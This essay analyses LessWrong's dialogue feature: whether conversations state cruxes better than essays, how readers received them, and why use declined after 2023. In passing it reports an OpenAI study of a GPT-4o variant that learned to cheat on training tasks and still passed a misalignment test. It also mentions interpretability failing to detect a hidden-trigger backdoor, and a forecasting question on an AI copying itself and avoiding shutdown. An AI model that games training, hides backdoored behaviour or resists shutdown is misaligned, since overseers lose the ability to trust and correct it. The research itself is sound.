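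The best argument for dialogues in this dispute is that Greenblatt could say in a comment what would change his own mind, but he couldn't oblige anyone on the other side to say whether the same thing mattered to them. Shah, who worked at DeepMind, replied to the same essay but mostly agreed with Greenblatt.

This is only one case, and Greenblatt had been refining his position for months before the dialogue. If he had met Nanda before writing the comment, they might have spent their time discussing what "ambitious success" meant.

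### Why the count is unreliable

Mateusz, who moderated the debate, invited Bushnaq because he disagreed with Segerie's essay. Bushnaq warned at the start that his views were not mainstream among interpretability researchers and that Nanda might answer quite differently. He promptly agreed that current interpretability was of basically no practical use, a large part of what Segerie had set out to prove. If Nanda had taken part in his place, they would probably have spent the hour debating that point.

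The subjects also overlap less than the titles suggest. Segerie's essay discusses twenty theories, the careers of junior researchers, and the danger of companies using safety research for publicity. In the debate he mainly discussed one question. A count of sharp statements per thousand words would be higher for the text with the narrower subject.

The essay also came before the debate. Segerie opened the debate with a heading from his essay, and both men could assume that the audience knew the rest. The essay and the people who commented on it therefore deserve some of the credit for anything the debate achieved. Segerie had help with the essay too, and thanks Nanda, whose list he was attacking, for feedback and discussions.

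Some dialogue partners are better than others at sharpening cruxes. Habryka and kave wrote one of the first dialogues, *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*. One reader praised kave as an "exemplary interlocutor" whose thoughtful moves had made progress possible on a tricky subject. A skilled questioner might have done as much by email, so the dialogue format may not explain the progress.

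Replies vary just as widely. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later essay written in reply to Segerie's, deliberately addresses strong, general forms of his criticism instead of his particular points, which is reasonable but moves away from a crux. An exchange in the essay's comments, which nobody had arranged, was more exacting. One person recommended studying the neural tangent kernel, a theory that approximates very wide networks with simpler mathematics. Another asked whether the theory had ever explained why a language model can do one real task and not another. The first person replied, "I don't think there are any," added that rival theories did no better, and described the analysis that could supply such an explanation.

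A fairer experiment would recruit perhaps twenty pairs of people who disagree. Half the pairs would write an essay and a reply, and half would write a dialogue, with the same time limit. Judges would then read the texts with names and formatting removed and count the statements that pass the test. LessWrong could have done something like this with people who matched through its partner-finding page.

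### What readers thought of the format

The LessWrong team launched dialogues because it believed that two people talking produce a kind of nuance that essays miss. When the team asked for feedback on the site in late 2023, users disagreed about whether dialogues had achieved this.

One user thought that dialogues were generally poor to read and that the good ones were more like interviews, in which someone with something to say finds it easier to tell a curious listener than to write a post. This user suggested dropping the name "dialogue". Another user found a few dialogues interesting and most mediocre.

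Another user had expected to dislike dialogues, thinking people would talk past each other in private jargon and make little effort to help the reader. The user said this sometimes happened, but that dialogues also showed where people's intuitions came from, which helped the user predict what else they would think. Someone else rated dialogues as pretty good for a similar reason and named *AI Timelines* as a favourite.

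Knowing where someone's intuitions come from is valuable, but it differs from knowing what would change their mind. The timelines dialogue offers both, and a reader could enjoy Erdil's explanation of his caution without noticing that nobody had found a way to test it. The preference for interviews also makes sense, because an interviewer's job is to make one person's views clear, while two people looking for a crux have to abandon several bad candidates first, and the reader has to read them all.

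These comments came from people who chose to answer, on a thread where others said they had never read a dialogue. They describe what individual readers got out of the format, but they aren't enough to tell what most readers thought.

### Proposals for better debates

In May 2023, five months before dialogues launched, tsvibt complained that "debates usually suck". tsvibt wrote that people talk past each other, waste effort on claims that are not cruxes, and cite statistics that mean little when nobody can look into them during the conversation. tsvibt called the proposed remedies "armchair speculation", but the list is a useful guide to what the dialogue feature left out.

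LessWrong dialogues already allow two of tsvibt's remedies. tsvibt wanted debaters to talk without fixed turns and to meet several times, so that they could collect data or find a shorter answer between meetings.

Most of the others need extra people. Each debater would bring a "second", someone who shares their view and can look things up or step in to make a point. One group of helpers would check facts, map the argument, and keep a visible list of stated cruxes. Facilitators would ask the debaters to paraphrase each other, point out when someone avoided a question, and check whether the claim under discussion was a crux for anyone.

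Segerie's commenters did some of these jobs. He had argued that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability, citing ARENA, a training programme where 14 of the 16 final projects were on the subject. The person who had run the programme replied that the projects were mainly for practising engineering and group work. The participants had also spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers. The reply was a useful check on his evidence, but it came after most people had read the essay.

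Nobody kept a record of the cruxes and asked the speakers to confirm them, which was the most important job on the list. Mateusz could have asked Segerie whether he would support interpretability if people could understand a network's short description. If Segerie had said yes, he would have turned his doubt into a statement of what would change his mind.

tsvibt's readers added proposals of their own. One would have both sides write statements of up to 10,000 words and exchange them at the same moment. Each side would then spend a day revising, and they would repeat this until neither wanted to change anything. The public would see only the final versions, side by side. This would get rid of weak arguments, since an opponent could demolish them before anyone else read them. But the proposer said plainly that the participants would be trying to persuade the public and not each other, so neither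 would have a reason to say what would change their mind.

Another reader worried that without fixed turns the more forceful speaker would take over. Someone replied by suggesting a format borrowed from congressional hearings, in which each person gets 20 minutes to cross-examine the other and may interrupt at will. In a written version, one person could spend a round only asking questions, and the other would have to answer each one. That would suit a search for cruxes, because "Would you still believe this if I were right?" is easy to dodge when the person being asked can change the subject.

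Someone else suspected that debates are contests for status and that people who want the truth should use another word. LessWrong had renamed its feature, previously called "debates", for much the same reason.

tsvibt would have begun with concrete questions that data can settle, such as whether people should take a certain food supplement, and moved on to AI policy only once the methods were working. LessWrong opened dialogues to every topic at once. With a run of simple questions first, the team could have compared the cruxes people named with what the data later showed.

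### Looking back a year later

LessWrong holds a yearly vote, the LessWrong Review, on posts that are at least a year old. The fifty or so that readers think have lasted best get a prominent place on the site. Segerie's essay was among those chosen for 2023.

The vote also prompts authors to reconsider what they wrote. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie marked about forty of his own claims with symbols showing how likely he now thought each was to be correct. He was more than 90% confident that he had been right about the slow progress of reverse engineering, but less than 10% confident in his warning that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish.

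He gave a probability of somewhere between 30% and 70% to his claim that detecting deception with interpretability was "out of reach". He now preferred to say that checking for deception without interpretability was much simpler. This claim is better because researchers can test it by trying both methods on the same deceptive model.

He had become more optimistic about interpretability overall, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that control a model through its activations. New research had moved him more than any argument had. In his notes on the transcript, he added that a paper on such features had changed his mind a little.

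He still saw problems. One feature-finding method captured only 65% of the variation in a model's activity, so a model rebuilt from it would be very poor. He also said the approach should fail completely if researchers look for features in a model with a hidden trigger but use only text that never sets it off, because they will not see the bad behaviour they are looking for.

Another reader wrote that the essay's claim about deception had been true in 2023 but was "simply no longer true as of 2025", citing OpenAI's study of a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. The model passed OpenAI's main test for misalignment, but a feature associated with a toxic persona was more active than in the original model. A different reader said the essay had been one of three early influences on their thinking about the field. They would not recommend it to newcomers in 2025 but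 wished there were more sceptical writing like it.

They could grade the essay because Segerie had listed many separate claims. A conversation can be graded too if someone writes the claims down, as Kokotajlo did with his six stages and three columns of odds. The debate with Bushnaq has no such list, so readers must extract the predictions before they can check who turned out to be right.

### An experiment on cruxes about AI risk

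The closest thing to systematic evidence is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants were all specialists in the field, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

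This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views as much as possible. One of the strongest questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Neither group changed its estimate much. The concerned participants ended with a median probability of 20%, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The best questions pass all four conditions of the test for a sharp crux, but learning the answer to one of them would, on average, close the gap by only about one percentage point out of roughly twenty, or 5%.

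Part of the reason is arithmetical. Let *C* be the catastrophe and *E* an event that might happen before 2030. A consistent forecaster's probabilities have to satisfy

P(*C*) ≥ P(*E*) × P(*C* given *E*).

Suppose a sceptic assigns a probability of 0.12% to the catastrophe and 10% to the event. If the event happens, the sceptic's probability of catastrophe can rise to at most 0.12% ÷ 10%, or 1.2%. It could reach 12% only if the sceptic had given the event a probability of 1% or less.

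The most useful question is therefore about something that one side expects and the other almost rules out. Kokotajlo and Erdil found one at dinner, about how soon AI assistants could run Kokotajlo's experiments for him. Dialogue partners could look for such questions by each listing a few events and swapping probabilities before they begin to argue.

The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe damage in the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned participants 40%. Much of the original gap seems to have been about how soon and how suddenly the damage would come, which would have been a better subject for a dialogue than whether AI is dangerous.

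The study cannot show whether dialogues state cruxes more sharply than essays, because it had no comparison group that wrote essays. Unlike most pairs on LessWrong, the participants also had organisers who kept them looking for forecasting questions. The short-term search accepted only questions that would have an answer by 2030, so it would have excluded anything that only later events could settle, even if both sides agreed it was their real crux.

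## How much the feature was used after launch

LessWrong users wrote a burst of dialogues in the autumn of 2023 and seem to have written far fewer since. Nobody appears to have published a count by month or year, so the evidence is dated examples, one survey, and comments by users and developers. LessWrong gained about 30,000 posts between 2017 and 2024, or roughly 80 a week, so the ten or so dialogues that existed at launch would equal about an eighth of a typical week's posts.

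### A busy autumn

The LessWrong team was trying out the feature a month before it opened to everyone. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, jacobjacob of the LessWrong team asked how many dialogues with at least 20 karma would appear between 6 and 14 September. He also asked whether any dialogue would pass 200 karma by the 14th, and traders put the chance at 2% when the market closed. Team members wrote much of the early material, and at least one of them helped write each of the five dialogues linked in *Announcing Dialogues*.

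The October launch brought in other people. About twenty users listed topics in the launch thread, and someone from Manifold, who had already drafted a proposal, warned that Manifold might steal the idea. jacobjacob started more prediction markets, including one on which Lightcone team member would be responsible for the highest-karma dialogue by December and another on how many dialogues would have more than 200 karma by April 2024. These markets were a good way to get colleagues competing, but they rewarded popularity. A market on whether either participant would change their mind would have suited the feature's purpose better.

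On 5 November, LessWrong held an *Online Dialogues Party* (2023) in Gather.Town, a virtual space where people can video chat when their characters are near each other. The four-hour party began with time to find topics and ended with prizes for the first dialogue published and for the "spookiest", "most beautiful" and "least wrong" ones. A post about the Kelly criterion, a formula for deciding how much money to bet, links to the party's announcement. It was published at 3.26 p.m. Pacific time, 34 minutes before the closing session, so its authors probably wrote it at the party.

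Everyone who came to the party was willing to write, had the afternoon free and could look for a topic with the others there, which removed several obstacles at once. Eleven days later, the team announced dialogue matching in *New LessWrong feature*. Matching could introduce two people, but they still had to find a time.

Posts that set up dialogues often received more karma than the dialogues themselves. LessWrong's tag page for dialogues shows 160 karma and 131 comments for Ben Pace's poll of possible topics, and 107 karma for the announcement of dialogue matching. Habryka and Max H's dialogue about AI risk had 34 karma, and the Kelly criterion post had 26. "After Alignment", a conversation between RogerDearnaley and Seth Herd that was published on 2 December and takes about 25 minutes to read, had 17 karma and two comments.

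Traders on Manifold at one point gave Holly Elmore and Rob Miles's dialogue about advocacy an 83% chance of being among the top fifty posts in the LessWrong Review for 2023. They gave the post announcing the original "debates" feature a 6% chance.

### How many users knew how to make one

The 2023 LessWrong community survey had 558 respondents, of whom 389 answered a question about which site features on a list they already knew how to use. About 20% of those 389, or roughly 78 people, knew how to make a dialogue.

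Someone can know how to make a dialogue without ever making one, so the question's wording matters. The figure was still low enough to surprise people. The creator of a small prediction market about the 2024 survey noted that the team had promoted the feature heavily. Traders gave a 36% chance that the next survey would omit the question. The survey's organiser had no advice, since the "New Dialogue" button was already directly below "New Post".

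This result is less bad than it sounds, because only about 35% of respondents had ever published a post, and the rest had little reason to open the menu that contained the button. If everyone who knew how to make a dialogue was in that 35%, then 20 out of 35, or 57%, of the people who wrote posts knew how. This is the most favourable reading, because fewer people answered the question about features and some who knew how may never have posted. But it suggests that many of the people most likely to write dialogues had seen the button and not used it.

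### The EA Forum's debate week

The EA Forum adopted the feature in November 2023 for a more specific purpose, a week of debate about where to give before its users voted in a Donation Election. Toby Tremlett and Lizka announced the week in *Introducing Dialogues Donation Debate Week* and suggested invitations that people could copy. In one, the sender defended giving to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund and ended with "Change my mind!" In another, the sender was unsure whether AI safety should be their top cause for the long-term future and wanted help to "clarify my cruxes".

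Donation Debate Week was a good plan for getting people to state cruxes. Everyone had the same broad question, and voting ran from 1 to 15 December, so changing someone's mind could change their vote. An organiser wrote on the event's topic page, *Donation Debate Week (Giving Season 2023)* (2023), that they hoped to see rough calculations and "identification of what the cruxes that drive different conclusions are".

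The clearest result was "Dialogue on Donation Splitting", a seven-minute read that JP Addison posted on 28 November, the last day of the week. It earned 58 karma and seven comments. A personal essay about giving, posted about an hour earlier, earned 64 karma and four comments, so readers treated the dialogue much like an ordinary post.

Few other dialogues seem to have followed. About six months later, the ten most recent entries in the log of posts added to the EA Forum's *Donation Election (2023)* topic included four charities' reviews or plans, three notices about the vote, and this one dialogue. In the thread for finding partners, a user had offered to debate "patient philanthropy", the idea of investing money now to give more later.

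Seven days was very little time to find a partner, agree on a question, write and publish, especially with a tool that was new to everyone. The organisers could have opened the thread for finding partners two weeks earlier. They had also warned that they might remove the feature if few people used it, which was honest but gave users little reason to get into the habit of using it.

### After 2023

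By March 2024, the dialogue button had moved from the main menu to users' profile pages, and it later moved again. The profile page was a reasonable place, because someone looking at a profile may already want to talk to that person, but people starting a post would no longer see the button and think of dialogues. The move cannot explain the survey result, since the organiser was describing the button's old position, but it probably reduced use further afterwards.

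In a later comment on the launch post, a user was sad that dialogues were "not getting as much use" and suggested putting them in the comment section. If two people were replying back and forth, the site would offer them a dialogue instead, which they could start with a single button.

This is probably the best proposal anyone made for reviving the feature. Two people who have each replied three times in a comment thread already have a partner and a claim to dispute, and have shown they are willing to argue in public. The site would not have to predict from voting records who might want to talk, as matching had tried to do.

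The feature continued to work for people who sought it out. Davidad and Alfour, who used it in January 2026, already had strong opinions on their subject and a plan for the conversation, so they needed little encouragement from the site.

Some of the decline probably came from lower activity across LessWrong rather than from the format itself. Many measures of site activity peaked in 2023, after ChatGPT and two widely read articles by Yudkowsky brought in new readers, and were lower in 2024. Dialogues launched near that peak, so their number was likely to fall even if the same share of users kept writing them.

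### Effort and partners

The two users who disagreed about whether dialogues earn enough karma for the work may both have been right. The one who found dialogues laborious described spending a lot of time working out which beliefs fit another person's words, and then articulating their own model of the subject. Someone who finds either task easy will finish much sooner.

A commenter in the same thread thought that dialogues between people with different beliefs were harder to write and less pleasant to read than posts, but often better at helping a group reach true beliefs. Two friends who mostly agree can produce something enjoyable in an hour, while two people who disagree about everything from the value of mentors to the purpose of the field may spend that hour working out what the other means.

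Readers vote for dialogues they enjoyed or learned from, and they cannot see how long each one took to write. Karma therefore gives people a reason to write interviews and friendly conversations, which take less time, even though the team also wanted dialogues to expose disagreements.

The same commenter thought that all posts, including dialogues, received too little karma compared with comments. Someone can post an objection as a comment in five minutes and start getting votes, while a dialogue about the same objection requires an invitation, an agreement to publish and several rounds of writing before anyone can vote on it.

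A dialogue also takes several people's time at once. Habryka and the three forecasters each spent three hours writing *AI Timelines*, or about 12 hours in total. One of them could have spent those 12 hours writing an essay on any free evenings, and published it without asking anyone's permission.

The need for a partner probably explains how much the feature was used better than karma does. Habryka had advised people to start with friends, colleagues or authors they knew of. That is easy for someone who works at Lightcone's offices in Berkeley, but 60% of the survey's respondents did not attend LessWrong meetups, and 73% had no other in-person contact with the community in their daily lives. More than 80% had never visited the community in California. Most users would have had to invite a stranger whose writing they admired, which can feel awkward even if the software makes it easy to do.

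Some people with well-developed views also prefer to argue elsewhere. In another LessWrong discussion, someone who had spent years on the disputed topic did not expect a short chain of comments to change either side's mind. They thought the only good medium for such arguments was "direct, non-public, in-person communication", though they considered LessWrong one of the least bad alternatives. Dialogues give people more room than comment chains but are still public, so a better editor would not have removed this person's main objection.

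The events of November 2023 fit this explanation. LessWrong gathered willing people in one virtual room, and a post about betting appeared the same afternoon. The EA Forum got at least one dialogue in a week when it set a common subject and a deadline. Neither event made writing easier or changed how karma worked. The team could have tested whether most people just needed a regular appointment by holding a dialogue party every month.

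### Email, short discussions and the team's attention

A LessWrong curator chose Elmore and Miles's conversation, one of the most successful dialogues, for special promotion. The emails that would announce it to more than 10,000 people looked "a bit broken for dialogues", so the curator postponed the promotion by two or three days to let the team fix them.

That delay is far too short to explain years of low use, and LessWrong later curated the December dialogue about mechanistic interpretability. The curator also asked for a list of highlights at the start of the dialogue or some takeaways at the end, and thought that somebody other than the participants might be better at choosing them. This request dealt with a more lasting problem, because a reader who opens an email and finds a very long conversation needs a reason to start.

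Discussions on LessWrong also tend to be short-lived. One user proposed a front-page section for three "ongoing discussions", with authors pledging to keep answering comments. Another replied that LessWrong already notifies earlier commenters about new comments, which they start ignoring after about two weeks. The second user thought people would first have to see this as a problem, and that changes to the website could then encourage them to stay in discussions longer.

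Two weeks is long enough for most dialogues. Two people who each reply within a day, as the launch etiquette recommends, can write 14 turns in that time. The short life of discussions would mainly hurt people who followed Habryka's advice to publish early and continue in public. If each took three days to reply, they would write only four or five turns before readers lost interest. It would not have affected *AI Timelines*, which the participants wrote in a single session.

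The team's attention made a bigger difference. For most of the two years before the feature's launch, about four people had worked full-time on LessWrong. The team then grew to about six, and dialogues became their main project, alongside work on the site's speed and code. One team member, who a few months earlier had been unable to change the site without close supervision, built much of dialogue matching with help from colleagues and AI coding tools.

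By late 2024, Lightcone had proposed projects for the following years, but none of the main ones was about dialogues. It wanted to put AI writing tools into the editor, build AI tutors for ideas from the site, improve how donors choose AI safety projects, and perhaps start a research group to succeed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed. Its annual spending had also fallen from about $8 million to about $3 million.

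The team may have neglected the feature partly because few people used it. Few survey respondents knew how to make a dialogue, even though the team was still working on the feature and the button was in the main menu. After promoting it heavily and getting this result, the team had good reason to try something else. But the team had also created much of the early activity through its own conversations, the markets, the party and the matching page, so when it stopped, users had to arrange everything themselves.

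LessWrong's old editor sometimes corrupted shared documents for reasons the developers couldn't identify. Dialogues are shared documents, so this fault could destroy an afternoon's work by two people. It was one reason the developers wanted a new editor, although their main aim was to add features more quickly, especially ones that use AI. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced the replacement in 2026.

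### What people write instead

Fictional dialogues remained common after the feature launched. From the launch to the end of 2025, LessWrong users filed 19 single-author posts under the dialogue tag, not counting two about the feature itself. Five are from the last months of 2023, eight from 2024 and six from 2025. Most are invented conversations, which writers had been publishing on the site for more than a decade before the launch. They seem to have continued that practice rather than switched to fiction because the feature failed.

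Someone writing a fictional dialogue never has to wait for a reply, which is the most obvious difficulty with a real one. A fictional dialogue can still be a lot of work to write and to read. Steven Byrnes's "self-dialogue" of February 2025, about whether certain ways of training AI produce scheming, takes 46 minutes to read. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "On Fleshling Safety", from October 2025, takes 79 minutes. He published another dialogue, "The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect", eight days later.

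The 19 posts in the group had karma scores from −3 to 271, with a median of 43. Byrnes's post had 43 karma and one comment, while Yudkowsky's two had 258 and 139. Yudkowsky or Zack M. Davis wrote each of the seven posts with more than 130, so the high scores probably reflect the popularity of two skilled writers more than any preference among readers for invented conversations over real ones.

Other people still start from a real conversation but write it up differently. Two advocates on the EA Forum had discussed the same subject several times and kept saying they should write about it publicly. They recorded one conversation, gave the transcript to a language model and substantially revised the result. They decided not to share the transcript.

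For two busy people, talking and then publishing a single agreed essay is easier than writing a dialogue, because they can talk at normal speed and don't have to polish every turn. Readers get an organised essay instead of a long exchange with several false starts. But readers can't see who proposed each claim, who resisted it or what persuaded them. If a claim was a crux for only one of the two, the essay may present it as a reason they share.

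Turning speech into text with a language model does not always save time either. One LessWrong user dictated posts and had Claude clean up the transcripts, but on rereading found them "basically useless" and began rewriting everything by hand. The user mostly blamed the dictation, which lacked the detail needed to explain complicated ideas. A conversation might have worked better, because a partner would have asked for the missing details.

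LessWrong requires labels on AI-written text, but a moderator considered transcription a different use and thought text would not need a label if the model only lightly edited what someone said. The advocates' method involves more than light editing, so authors who used it on LessWrong would need to consider how much of the final wording was their own.

A LessWrong developer has also described plans for posts whose ideas readers can discuss with a language model. The author would write an introduction of five to ten paragraphs and give the model extensive background material. The author could then read the chats and correct the material when the model explained something badly.

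This would remove the need to find a partner or agree on a time, and the author might learn about many more objections than one partner would raise. It would suit explanations, which were among the original aims of dialogues, better than disagreements. If Ben asked the model whether ten successful students would change Ana's mind about the training course, it could answer only from what Ana had already written, so Ben would still have to ask her.
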